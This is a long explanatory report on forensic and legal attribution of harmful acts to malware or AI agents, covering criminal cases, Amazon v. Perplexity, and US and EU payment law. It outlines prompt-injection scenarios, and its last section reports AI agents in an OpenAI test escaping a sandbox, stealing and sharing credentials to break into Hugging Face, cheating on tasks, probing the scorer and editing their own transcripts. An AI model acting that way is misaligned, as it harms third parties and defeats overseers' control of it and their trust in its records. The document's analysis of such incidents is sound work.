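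The court required the two experts to meet, and they signed a joint statement without reservations. Lawyers for both sides put Ali's conclusions into a list of agreed facts for the jury. But the detective testified that he was not an expert on hacking and that he agreed with Ali, so only Ali's work supported the finding. Ali also leaves out software versions, dates and specific traces, to protect identities and avoid helping offenders, so other examiners can't check his analysis.

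At the trial in late 2025, F accepted the experts' finding on hacking and said instead that friends had used his phones while he was intoxicated. A search for malware could not have tested that claim. The prosecutor challenged it in cross-examination by putting to F that he had solicited indecent images over a Christmas period when he would have been at home.

The jurors asked how Telegram's cache worked and whether cached files would appear in the phone's camera roll. The second question mattered because if the app does not put pictures there by itself, someone probably saved them. Last, they asked about Ali's distinction between copied and automatically downloaded files, and how sure they had to be that F had intended to download the material. The judge told them that to convict on each count they had to be sure he had intended to download one of each category of material. They convicted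 him on every count in less than an hour.

Under the direction, if F had deliberately downloaded one image in a category, it no longer mattered how many more Telegram had fetched. But Ali had said only what was "likely" to have happened, and jurors in a criminal trial must be sure. F's request to join the group and his conversations helped to meet that standard.

### Julie Amero's classroom computer

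Julie Amero was a substitute teacher in Norwich, Connecticut. In October 2004, pornographic pop-up windows appeared on her classroom computer in front of seventh-grade pupils. Prosecutors said she had visited pornographic websites. According to Steel, the court barred the defence from arguing that malware had opened the windows. In January 2007, a jury convicted her on four counts of risk of injury to a minor, and she faced up to 40 years in prison.

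A group of outside experts then reviewed the testimony and a copy of the drive. They found adware (software that displays advertisements) that opened windows related to the user's searches and the sites she visited. Amero had opened a page that she could reasonably have taken for a site about hairstyles, but it contained pornographic material. The pornographic pages had loaded in such quick succession that a program had probably fetched them. One piece of spyware had arrived five days before the incident.

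The experts also found a basic error in the police evidence. A detective had told the jury that a red link on a page proved Amero had clicked it. But the browser showed visited links in olive green, and the page's code had coloured this one red. Neither the browser's cache nor the firewall logs contained any sign that anyone had opened the linked page.

Nobody had made a proper forensic image of the original drive, and someone had used the drive after the incident. The experts had only a logical image, which copies a volume as the operating system presents it, not the whole physical disk. Later use weakens both sides' evidence because it can add new records and overwrite old ones.

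The group was not neutral, either. Its best-known member, the software executive Alex Eckelberry, had helped Amero's new lawyer, according to Internet News' *New Trial For Teacher Convicted in Spyware Case*. The state police laboratory, which had no reason to favour Amero, provided better support for her. It examined the computer after the verdict, and its findings contradicted the detective's testimony, as The Hartford Courant's *Amero Granted New Trial* reports. Judge Hillary Strackbein set the verdict aside in June 2007 because the jury might have relied on false information. Strackbein was a trial judge, although Steel attributes the decision to an appellate court. The prosecution did not oppose the new trial, according to Fox News' *New Trial for Teacher Accused of Letting Kids Watch Porn*.

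The prosecution had also argued that Amero failed to stop her pupils from seeing the screen. The malware findings did not rebut this argument, because a teacher could be at fault for that failure even if adware had opened every window. No second jury considered the point, because Amero pleaded guilty to disorderly conduct in 2008.

### Letters on a laptop in India

In a much larger Indian case, examiners reported that an attacker had used malware to plant particular documents, and they gave the time of each delivery to the second. The case concerns violence at Bhima Koregaon in January 2018. According to Swami (2021), in *An idiot's guide to Bhima Koregaon hacking allegations*, the prosecution's evidence against the 16 accused includes letters about buying weapons from Nepal and a plot to assassinate Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Police found such letters on a laptop they had seized in April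 2018 from one of the accused, the prison-rights activist Rona Wilson.

Wilson's lawyers hired Arsenal Consulting, a forensic firm in Massachusetts. *Report I* (Spencer, 2021), by the firm's president, traced the infection to 13 June 2016. That afternoon, someone using the email account of Varavara Rao, a co-defendant, repeatedly urged Wilson to open a document, and at 6:18 pm Wilson replied that he had. At 7:14 pm, a program called NetWire first connected from his laptop to an attacker's server. NetWire is a remote access Trojan, which lets an outsider watch a computer and put files on it. It remained on the laptop for just over 22 months, and Spencer recovered its logs of Wilson's typing and other activity from 57 separate days.

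Spencer reconstructed the attacker's sessions to connect NetWire to the letters. One letter appeared on the laptop at 11:03:01 on 29 March 2017, during a session that ran from 11:02:23 to 11:03:26. He found a matching session for each of the ten documents that Wilson's lawyers had listed as most important to the prosecution. The session times and document times both come from file system records, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a match between separate sources.

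Other evidence supports the same conclusion. The attacker sent nine of the ten documents in compressed archives and unpacked them with a newer version of WinRAR than Wilson had. In one delivery that Spencer describes in full, the attacker renamed the program "Adobe.exe" and later deleted both it and the archive.

Some of the letters Wilson had allegedly written came from Word 2010 or 2013, but his laptop had only ever had Word 2007 or earlier. *Bhima Koregaon case*, the Indian magazine The Caravan's own examination of the disk, had already reported a similar mismatch. Such a mismatch would mean little for a letter Wilson had received, since the sender could have used any version.

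Spencer also found no sign that anyone had opened the ten documents or the hidden folder that contained them. Windows normally gives a document an object identifier when someone creates or first opens it, and none of the ten had one.

The records of Wilson's antivirus software are a second source of evidence. Spencer (2021), in *Report II*, used them to list the programs that ran on the morning of 11 January 2018. NetWire started a command window, which then received a command to unpack an archive whose name contained spaces. The command lacked the quotation marks that such a name requires, and the next command repeated it with the marks added. A few commands later, minutes of an alleged Maoist meeting appeared in the hidden folder. An automatic script could also contain a mistake, but it would be unlikely to correct it, so a person was probably typing the commands, which came through NetWire.

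*Report II* covered 24 more files, and Spencer tied 22 of them to the attacker. He called the other two suspicious because they were in a folder for unrelated video software, but he could not show how they got there.

Arsenal reported similar findings for two other defendants. The Register (2021) reported that Arsenal identified 14 documents on the lawyer Surendra Gadling's laptop that NetWire had delivered to a hidden folder. The Leaflet reported that in July 2017 the attacker created a hidden folder on the computer of Stan Swamy, a priest who died in custody, and added documents until June 2019.

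Spencer was working for the defence, and Swami expected the police laboratory to contest his findings. Spencer responds to such doubts by saying that any competent examiner with the same two forensic images can repeat the work, except perhaps for his section on the attacker's servers. This repeatability is an advantage over Ali's account.

The laptop's history after its seizure is a weaker point. The police did not follow proper procedure when they took Wilson's and Gadling's devices, according to The Caravan. The image of Wilson's disk dates from October 2018, almost six months later. Someone with access in between could have altered the disk, but to produce what Spencer found, they would have had to make the file system, the antivirus records and a thumb drive consistent with one another.

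Spencer's work does not identify the attacker, as Swami pointed out. The security company SentinelOne published its own report on the group in 2022 and found many victims with no connection to the case, according to The Times of India's *Did hacker-for-hire mercenary gangs target Bhima Koregaon-16?*. That report supports the claim that the attackers existed, but not that they delivered any particular letter. A court could doubt that Wilson put the letters on his laptop even if it did not know who did.

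In the summer of 2026, the courts were still deciding which defendants should be free on bail. The Siasat Daily's *Elgar Parishad* (2026) reported that a Supreme Court judge withdrew from hearing Gadling's bail request in July. At the end of August, a special court in Mumbai refused to cancel the bail of four defendants, including Rao, over their attendance at a press club event, according to Benwal's *Bhima Koregaon Case* (2026). Joshi, in *Bhima Koregaon*, reported the judge's holding that merely being at a gathering with co-accused does not automatically breach bail conditions. Bail rulings like this one do not settle how the letters reached Wilson's laptop.

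### Four tests

Examiners in these cases relied on four tests, which also apply to the American cases that Steel reviewed.

For a malware claim to hold, the malware must have been on the device and active at the time of the disputed act. Bandy's defence failed this test because the malware he blamed arrived too late. File dates can mislead. The outer file of one NetWire sample on Wilson's laptop is dated nearly seven weeks before the infection, so an examiner who took that as the date of arrival would have been wrong. Logs and first connections are better evidence that a program was running.

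**Capability.** The malware must have been able to perform the specific act in question. Adware that opens windows could explain what Amero's pupils saw, but not a letter in a hidden folder. The test is much less useful for a remote access Trojan, because someone who controls the whole computer can do almost anything with it. An agent with access to a bank account passes the test just as easily, since the user set it up to pay people.

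Examiners can use the timing of events to judge whether a person or a program produced them. In *People v. Dominguez*, which Brenner and colleagues cite, a computer expert noted that several browser favourites had appeared at exactly the same time, so a program might have added them. But a person who imports a list of favourites would leave the same pattern. Speed can show that nobody clicked on each item, but a person may still have started the process. Signs of human activity can also mislead, because the person who corrected the command on Wilson's laptop was apparently not Wilson. In disputes about agents, speed is even weaker evidence, since an agent works at the same pace whether or not the user wanted the result.

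**Surrounding activity.** If the user performed the disputed act, it should fit what else they were doing. F's conversations fitted the images on his phones, and Miller copied his illegal pictures in the same sessions as his legal ones. Wilson apparently never opened the letters. But an attacker who watches someone for months can imitate their habits. Spencer found that Wilson's attacker had copied some of Wilson's genuine files into the hidden folder, perhaps to make the forgeries less conspicuous.

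### Missing traces

All four tests depend on traces, and malware that runs only in working memory may leave very few. Ali had no copy of the memory of F's phones from the time of the downloads, and even a copy from the day of the arrest would have shown only what was running that day. He instead examined the sequence of records around the files to see whether someone had been using the phone or a hidden program had acted alone. This works because even a program that runs only in memory has to put the illegal files somewhere, and the device may record how they got there.

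The contents of memory sometimes survive on the disk, too, because a Windows computer saves them to a file when it hibernates. Spencer found a running copy of NetWire in the hibernation file that Wilson's laptop saved in January 2018. An attacker who relies on malware in memory must also infect the machine again after every restart, or leave something behind that restarts the malware. Wilson's attacker had put a script in the startup folder to do this.

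People also erase traces on purpose. On 11 June 2019, the day before police seized Swamy's computer, the attacker began deleting evidence of the intrusion from it, according to The Broodle's *Hackers Planted Files to Frame Indian Priest Who Died in Custody*. Arsenal found the timing extremely suspicious. It suggests that the attacker knew the police were coming, although it could be a coincidence.

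The presence of a deletion tool is ambiguous evidence by itself. Spencer found both legitimate and illegitimate use of such tools on Wilson's laptop. He could no longer recover the first copy of NetWire, but he dated its first connection from a small file it had left behind. The Caravan argued that it would be illogical for Wilson to delete only the information that could clear him and leave the incriminating letters. That is a good reason to doubt that Wilson was responsible for the deletions, but it does not establish what the missing information contained.

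A missing trace counts against a story only if the events described would probably have left that trace and the trace would probably have survived. Probability models of the malware defence express these likelihoods as numbers. The missing object identifiers on Wilson's laptop are useful evidence because opening a document normally creates one. Caffrey's clean disk counts for less if a Trojan could have erased itself without trace. The weight of a "no malware" report also depends on how thorough the search was. The detective in Amero's case told the jury that nobody had checked her computer for malware.

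## Rulings and statutes on whose act an AI agent's action is

If an examiner can show that an agent, not a person or a Trojan, sent a request to a company's server, a court still has to decide whose act it was. The answer can differ between a hacking charge, a contract claim and a disputed payment. The leading American ruling on agents, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, came from a civil dispute about online shopping. In August 2026, a federal appeals court concluded that the customer, not the company behind the agent, had "accessed" the store's computers.

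### How Comet shops on Amazon

In 2025, the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own machine and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. According to the appeals court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), when a user asks the Assistant to find a product, it takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The requests to Amazon still come from the browser on the user's computer.

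Before the release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store. Amazon's terms of service require agents to identify themselves and to stay on the public part of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law by Accessing Amazon* (2026). An agent can identify itself through the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends with its requests. Perplexity decided not to identify the Assistant this way, and Amazon alleged that it could not tell Comet's activity from a human customer's. The companies also dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon first blocked the Assistant.

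If Amazon's allegation is right, its server logs from that period are poor evidence of whether a person or an agent placed a particular order. An investigator would have to check the customer's machine or Perplexity's records.

### The March injunction and the August reversal

Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. The CFAA is primarily a criminal law, but it also lets victims sue if they lose at least $5,000 within a year. Amazon relied on the provision that prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and thereby obtaining information.

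On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction barring Comet's agent from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site while the case continued (PPC Land, *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts*, 2026). She had indicated in a tentative ruling that the question was close. In the written order, she found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. Perplexity appealed the next day, and the appeals court put the injunction on hold.

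Chesney's reasoning followed *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a site that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks, and it caused promotional messages to go out through Facebook to its users' friends. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held Power liable for continuing after Facebook told it to stop, because Power needed permission from Facebook as well as from the users.

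A three-judge panel of the same court threw out the injunction against Perplexity on 4 August 2026. Smith began with the word "whoever" in the CFAA, which refers to a person or an organisation. The Assistant is neither, "however advanced" it may be, so either the user or Perplexity had to be the one that accessed Amazon. The Supreme Court had explained in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that accessing a computer means entering the system or a part of it, and Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The panel took its clearest description of this arrangement from *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026), which supported Perplexity. Receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not by themselves amount to entry, so it was the user who had entered, with the Assistant's help.

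Perplexity had likened the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card number at the checkout. Amazon replied that Safari does not decide where to go next, whereas Perplexity's servers direct the Assistant through the store. It also pointed out that Perplexity had said the Assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper". At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung said that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy", according to Stockopedia. He suggested another possible analogy, in which the user gives Perplexity the key and Perplexity goes in.

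The panel also found no perfect analogy in the earlier cases. It noted that the *Power Ventures* court had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and analysed only whether that access was authorised. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a trial court had excused a browser extension that passively collected data Facebook had already sent to the user, but the Assistant does more than collect data.

The rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour, supported the panel's conclusion. The rule applies to civil lawsuits under the CFAA too, because the statute has the same meaning in civil and criminal cases. The panel also worried that if Perplexity was breaking into Amazon, a shopper who switched on the Assistant might be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding and abetting a crime. The judges thought it unlikely that Congress had intended that. The California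 claim failed for the same reason as the federal one.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, as FindLaw (2026) reported. The court refused on 10 September and left the panel's ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The panel had decided only that Amazon was unlikely to succeed on the record so far. It sent the case back to the trial court, where Amazon can still try to prove its claims with more evidence.

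### What the ruling leaves open

The panel expressly left open whether, on different facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant so closely that Perplexity itself enters Amazon's servers. It did not decide whether Perplexity was authorised, whether Amazon's costs counted as losses under the CFAA, or whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws, such as tort law. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the result but wrote that Perplexity "might not be out of the woods just yet".

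The outcome could depend on where the agent runs. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's analysis, warns developers that a court may rule differently if an agent contacts another company's servers directly. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already does this, since it works on its own virtual computer (Wu, *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, 2026). If a customer gave the same shopping request to Comet and to a cloud agent, a court might find that the customer accessed the store in the first case and that the provider did in the second. An investigator should therefore record where the browser was running.

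Wu would decide the matter by asking whose task the agent was carrying out. Courts would presume that an agent carrying out its user's task has the user's right to enter. A platform could defeat the presumption by identifying a particular access that served the provider's own purposes, such as using the customer's login to gather data for another project. Wu concedes that the platform never sees the instruction that defines the task. It would have to examine the requests that reached its servers and obtain the rest through discovery, in which each side of a lawsuit must hand over relevant evidence. The transcript would therefore be important evidence under Wu's test, while the panel's test depends mostly on network connections.

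The proposal builds on work by Orin Kerr, a legal scholar who has long argued for an agency test in cases of shared passwords. Under this test, a person who uses someone else's password is authorised only when acting as the account holder's agent. *AI Agents and the CFAA* (Kerr, 2026), a post published by Reason before the panel ruled, explains the test and describes how Kerr gave an assistant the password to an email account to collect students' assignments. In law, the assistant was then acting as Kerr. By contrast, in an earlier case, a man called Rich had bought a password from an employee of a legitimate LendingTree customer and used it for his own profit, which put him in the same position as someone who had stolen it. Kerr also cites an employee who was given a key to his employer's house to feed the pets, and who trespassed when he used it to enter for another reason.

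The comparison with an employee is harder to apply to software. Suppose a user gives an agent a bank password to pay invoices, and hidden text in one invoice makes it send money to a stranger. The payment is outside the errand, like the employee's second visit to the house, but a program can't be held liable as the employee could be for trespass. Wu argues that only the provider behind the program can exceed the authority the user gave. Wu's exception wouldn't apply to the provider here, because the payment served the attacker's purpose and not the provider's.

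Kerr also asked whether a login creates a private space when a shop uses accounts mainly to track customers and calculate delivery costs, as many do. Earlier cases treated a login as a gate around private information, such as messages or a police database. The panel did not need to answer Kerr's question because it never reached the question of authorisation.

### The platform's side

Amazon's strongest argument is that it runs the computers and had clearly told Perplexity to stay away. In its petition for rehearing, Amazon complained that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents" (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, 2026). The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, supported the petition, arguing that the panel had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control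 over the Assistant and that companies could no longer tell when an agent's operator is responsible for it (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026).

Amazon's evidence of harm was weaker. Amazon said that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, and that it created security risks. The panel noted that only one of the risks in Amazon's expert declaration involved a shopping website, and that the website was not Amazon's. This criticism is reasonable, but it doesn't show that shopping agents are safe.

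Platforms can still enforce their terms as contracts. The data company hiQ won an important CFAA ruling against LinkedIn in 2022, but LinkedIn later won on breach of contract. Ropes & Gray recount that the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ. Amazon's conditions on agents apply to customers who deploy agents, not to companies such as Perplexity. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* reports that Amazon initially suspended some customers' accounts but then changed its mind. IAPP thinks customers may be the more appropriate target, since a principal is generally liable for what an agent does.

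In comments published with McCarthy's analysis, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against the customers the panel wanted to protect, since the court has identified them as the ones who accessed Amazon's computers. The customers would have a good argument from *Van Buren*, in which the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who was entitled to use a database did not exceed his authorised access by searching it for a forbidden purpose. Wu argues that a shopper with a valid password who uses forbidden software is in a similar position. However, the Supreme Court has not ruled on that question, and a technical block aimed at a particular tool is harder to dismiss than a prohibition in the terms of service.

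### Access is not intent

The panel identified the user as the person who entered Amazon's computers, but it did not find that the user intended everything the agent did there. It was deciding whether one company could obtain an injunction against another, and no user was on trial. Nobody disputed that Comet's users wanted it to shop on Amazon.

Suppose a user asks an agent to collect a supplier's current prices, and the agent finds the price list behind a login page, guesses a default password and downloads the list. On the panel's reasoning, a court could say that the user accessed the supplier's computer with the help of a tool. But to convict her under the provision that Amazon relied on, a jury would have to be sure that the access was intentional. Her request for prices is evidence that she wanted the information, but not that she wanted anyone to guess a password.

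A prosecutor would also have to address whether the user knew she lacked permission for the access. In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), a case about doctors prescribing controlled drugs, the Supreme Court held that once a doctor shows he was authorised to prescribe, prosecutors must prove that he knew or intended that the particular prescriptions were unauthorised. The case concerned a different statute, but it gives a user a basis for arguing that prosecutors must prove she knew the access was forbidden. Useful evidence would include an instruction to get the list "whatever it takes", a warning she had read, or an earlier session in which the agent had done the same thing and she had kept the results. Carelessness about the agent's settings would be weaker evidence, because the provision requires intention and recklessness is not enough.

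Perplexity argued that any intent the Assistant appears to have belongs to the user, since the software has none of its own. At the hearing, Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" The panel did not answer. Wu agrees with Perplexity that intent must belong to a human and would attribute it to the user whose task the agent was carrying out. This works well when the user asked for the disputed act, but badly when the agent guesses a password that nobody asked it to guess, because the argument assumes that the act was part of the task, which is what the parties would be disputing. If no human intended the access, there may have been no crime under this provision, even though someone suffered a loss and may be able to sue.

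No published criminal case appears to have tested these arguments. The panel found "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents, and the analyses by Kerr, Wu, McCarthy and Ropes & Gray do not mention a criminal defendant who blamed an AI agent. A defendant may have done so in a police interview or an unreported trial, which is where many people who blamed malware did so.

### The stranger who plants the instruction

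The panel's definition of access also makes it harder to prosecute the author of a prompt injection. An attacker might hide a command in an invoice and email it to a business address that accepts documents. The user's own agent opens the invoice, logs in to the bank with a valid password and makes the transfer. If sending instructions to an agent does not amount to entering the computers it visits, the attacker can argue that he never accessed the bank's computer. The argument has limits, because the panel was discussing a company whose customers wanted its help, and it left open whether control over an agent could amount to entry.

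One argument available to prosecutors rests on a general federal provision, 18 U.S.C. § 2(b). Under it, a person who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if he did it himself is punishable as if he had done it. This describes fairly well a person who uses someone else's agent to get into an account. Civil cases offer some support too. IAPP cites *Ryanair v. Booking Holdings*, in which the airline sued over the scraping of a ticket portal that required a login. Booking sought dismissal, arguing that it had not accessed the portal itself, but in 2022 a federal court in Delaware allowed Ryanair to argue that Booking had induced others to do so.

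Another part of the CFAA covers anyone who knowingly transmits a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. A planted instruction to delete a company's files would fit. An instruction to forward confidential emails might not, because the statute defines "damage" as harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems, and copying leaves the originals intact. For a stolen payment, wire fraud may be the simpler charge, since it covers schemes to obtain money by deception and doesn't require entry into any computer. California's statute is broader than the CFAA in that it also covers a person who knowingly and without permission "causes" a computer "to be accessed".

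All these charges require proof of who wrote the text and what they meant it to do. The text in the transcript can show why the agent acted without showing who wrote it. A researcher may have published the same words as a harmless demonstration, or an attacker may have copied them into a document that an innocent supplier then forwarded.

Lawmakers could settle some of these questions by amending the CFAA to cover people who operate agents. Ropes & Gray report growing interest in federal and state legislation that addresses agents directly. An amendment would have to specify the required state of mind. If it made operators criminally responsible for every unauthorised access by their agents, the user who asked for a price list could be guilty of hacking without knowing about the password.

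### California's AB 316

In California civil cases, defendants who developed, modified or used artificial intelligence that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". AB 316 introduced this rule, which took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code.

Suppose the $4,800 that the bookkeeper's agent paid to a stranger in the invoice example belonged to a small company. If the company sues the bookkeeper or the agent's provider, AB 316 prevents either from arguing in defense that the agent acted by itself. The company must still prove its claim, which in a negligence case means showing that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss.

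The statute preserves other defences and still allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The bookkeeper could argue that hidden text in the invoice redirected the agent, that nobody in her position would have expected this, or that the provider had ignored a known weakness. If the cause was model error, she has no hostile outsider to blame, and her best evidence may be that she chose a reputable product and set sensible payment limits. Whether the cause was prompt injection or model error can therefore affect how a court divides the loss.

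The defence that AB 316 forbids may be hard to distinguish from the evidence it permits, because "the agent did it by itself" is a statement about causation, and the statute allows evidence about causation. A sensible reading is that a defendant may explain how the agent went wrong but can't argue that its autonomy means no person is responsible. AB 316 concerns actions brought by a plaintiff, so a prosecutor must still prove a criminal defendant's intent.

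### Contracts that software makes

Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that covers automated transactions. It defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that a person uses to initiate an action or respond to electronic records without an individual reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what they were doing or read the terms. A user who lets an agent buy supplies therefore can't cancel an order just because she never looked at it.

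Section 9, not section 14, determines whose order it was. Under section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". A party can prove this in any way, including by showing that a security procedure, such as a password check, is effective. The official comments give the example of a computer that its owner has programmed to order goods when stock falls to a certain level. The order is attributable to the owner, even though the owner did nothing when it was placed.

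An agent that buys printer paper on request fits this example, but one that follows hidden text on a seller's web page and orders forty printers fits it much less well, because the owner set no rule that led to the purchase. The seller would emphasise that the owner chose the tool and gave it a valid password. The owner would reply that the password shows which account placed the order, but attribution under section 9 depends on whose act it was. If the seller planted the text, a court would have good reason to reject the seller's claim. If a third party planted it on an honest seller's page, either the owner or the seller has to bear the loss though both are innocent, and UETA doesn't clearly determine which.

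UETA's rule on mistakes helps the owner little. Section 10 lets an individual undo certain errors made while dealing with another party's electronic agent, if that agent gave no opportunity to correct them. It was written for someone who types 100 instead of 10 on a shop's website, but in the printer example the mistake came from the buyer's own software.

### Disputed payments in the United States

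Payment law addresses the narrower question of whether the account holder authorised the transfer. For consumer accounts in the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing rule, Regulation E, define an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiated without actual authority and that brought the consumer no benefit. If the consumer reports a lost or stolen card or code within two business days of learning of the loss, liability is usually limited to $50. Under the Act, the bank bears the burden of proving that a transfer was authorised.

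However, a transfer does not count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the card, code or other means of access to the person who made it, unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person's authority had ended. The official commentary applies this exception to a relative or colleague who takes more than the consumer allowed, so the consumer bears the whole loss.

If an agent picks the wrong supplier, the consumer will probably bear the loss. Either the agent is the consumer's tool, so the consumer initiated the payment, or the provider made the payment after the consumer had given it the password. A consumer who notices a wrong payment should therefore tell the bank at once that the agent no longer has permission, because the notice may protect her against the next one.

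The consumer has a better argument that a transfer was unauthorised if prompt injection caused it. The attacker is another person, had no authority, and never received the password from her. The commentary also treats a transfer as unauthorised when a criminal obtained the means of access through fraud or robbery. The bank would answer that the attacker never obtained the password, since the agent she had chosen made the transfer. Regulation E was not written for an agent that follows a stranger's instructions while using a password the consumer willingly gave it, so the result is uncertain.

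Citibank's terms treat everything a customer's agent does as the customer's own act. For consumer accounts, those terms can't settle whose act it is, because the Act does not allow a contract to waive the rights it gives consumers. If a court decides that a hijacked agent's payment is unauthorised under the Act, a bank can't make the consumer pay for it by defining it as authorised.

A user who pays suppliers' invoices may well have a business account, which is subject to different rules from a consumer account. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the states have adopted, a bank can often treat a payment order as the customer's if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. The customer may have to bear the loss even if it never authorised the payment. A bank can therefore win a dispute with a business by producing a log of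 a successful security check, which would not be enough in a dispute with a consumer.

### Disputed payments in the European Union

When a customer denies having authorised a payment, Article 72 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive requires the bank to prove that it authenticated and correctly recorded the transaction and that no technical fault affected it. A record that a card, app or password was used is "not necessarily" enough alone to prove that the customer authorised the payment, or that she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. To prove fraud or gross negligence, the bank must supply supporting evidence.

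The article separates a login from consent, and an investigator of an agent's payment has to do the same. The words "not necessarily" still allow a court to give a log considerable weight when other evidence is consistent with it.

European payment approvals can provide that other evidence. For most online payments, the bank must use strong authentication tied to the specific amount and payee, and must show both to the customer. If the user in the invoice example approved "$4,800 to Northfield Supplies" on her phone, that approval is much stronger evidence of her consent than a password entry. The record is much weaker evidence if the agent could have read the code from her messages and entered it for her. An investigator needs to know which device received the request and whether the agent had access to it.

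A customer can still lose the dispute even if she shows that she did not authorise the payment. The directive requires customers to take reasonable steps to protect their security credentials, and a customer who breaches this duty through gross negligence can bear the entire loss. A bank might argue that giving a password to an unvetted agent is gross negligence. That argument is stronger if the bank had warned the customer about agents, and weaker if the agent connected through a licensed payment service, which the directive permits. In November 2025, EU negotiators reached a provisional agreement on a regulation to replace the directive. The European Commission's original proposal kept the principle that recorded use does not necessarily prove authorisation.

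## Reported incidents and what their investigators could establish

Courts have decided very little about harmful actions by AI agents, so the best-documented cases come from companies that investigated incidents on their own systems. Some of these companies had the agent's full transcript, which the bank in the invoice example lacks. Yet in the best-known incident of 2026, the company with the transcripts took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

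### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, an intruder broke into part of the systems behind its live service and took credentials and some internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. The company used its own AI agents to reconstruct the timeline from a log of more than 17,000 events.

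The log showed what the intruder had done, but not which model was involved or who was running it. Hugging Face suggested two possibilities, both of which were wrong: a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated, or a freely downloadable model that had none.

The agents were OpenAI's. OpenAI said in a technical report that it had been testing how well two models, an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the tests with some safeguards switched off, in a sandbox, a closed environment that was supposed to keep the agents off the internet. The agents got out through a previously unknown flaw. They then found exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face users and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

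One agent found 14 of these user credentials and shared them with the others. Whenever an agent used one, Hugging Face's account records would have pointed to a customer who had no part in OpenAI's tests.

OpenAI did not at first connect the intrusion with its tests. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems led its security staff to the tests. They found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account at another company, and on 20 July they warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the break-in.

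Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies that reply as the moment when OpenAI realised what had happened. OpenAI's report is more cautious and treats the matching credentials as evidence of a possible connection. That caution is justified, because stolen credentials circulate and two intruders can have the same ones. But Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account, and two unrelated intruders would be very unlikely to share all three.

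Hugging Face's evidence included a clue to the source, but confirming it required OpenAI's records. OpenAI had missed several warnings, which shows that a provider can hold a complete record of a harmful action for weeks without anyone understanding it. A monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and responders traced it to the tests, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop them. In early July, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal server. They took the server offline, and the tests resumed two days later.

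### What the agents were trying to do

Investigators also reached different conclusions about motive. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Hugging Face identified roughly 17,600 actions in its forensic analysis and found that the goal was to steal solutions to the tests. OpenAI also let in outside investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked.

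METR's explanation is more convincing. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they had already worked out the answers by cheating. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject any answer they had not obtained in the intended way, a problem that stolen solutions would not have solved. Hugging Face could see which files the intruder took but had to infer why.

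METR's evidence has weaknesses too. Its team relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the material and described them as often unreliable. Some of the agents' communications were missing from the data. METR also found that agents had made small changes to about 7 percent of the transcripts, so even a provider's session records need checking against another source.

Under this report's definitions, the intrusion was model error, because neither OpenAI nor an outsider had asked for it. But OpenAI had asked the agents to break into something, so the intrusion was closer to what they were asked to do than it would have been for an agent that pays invoices.

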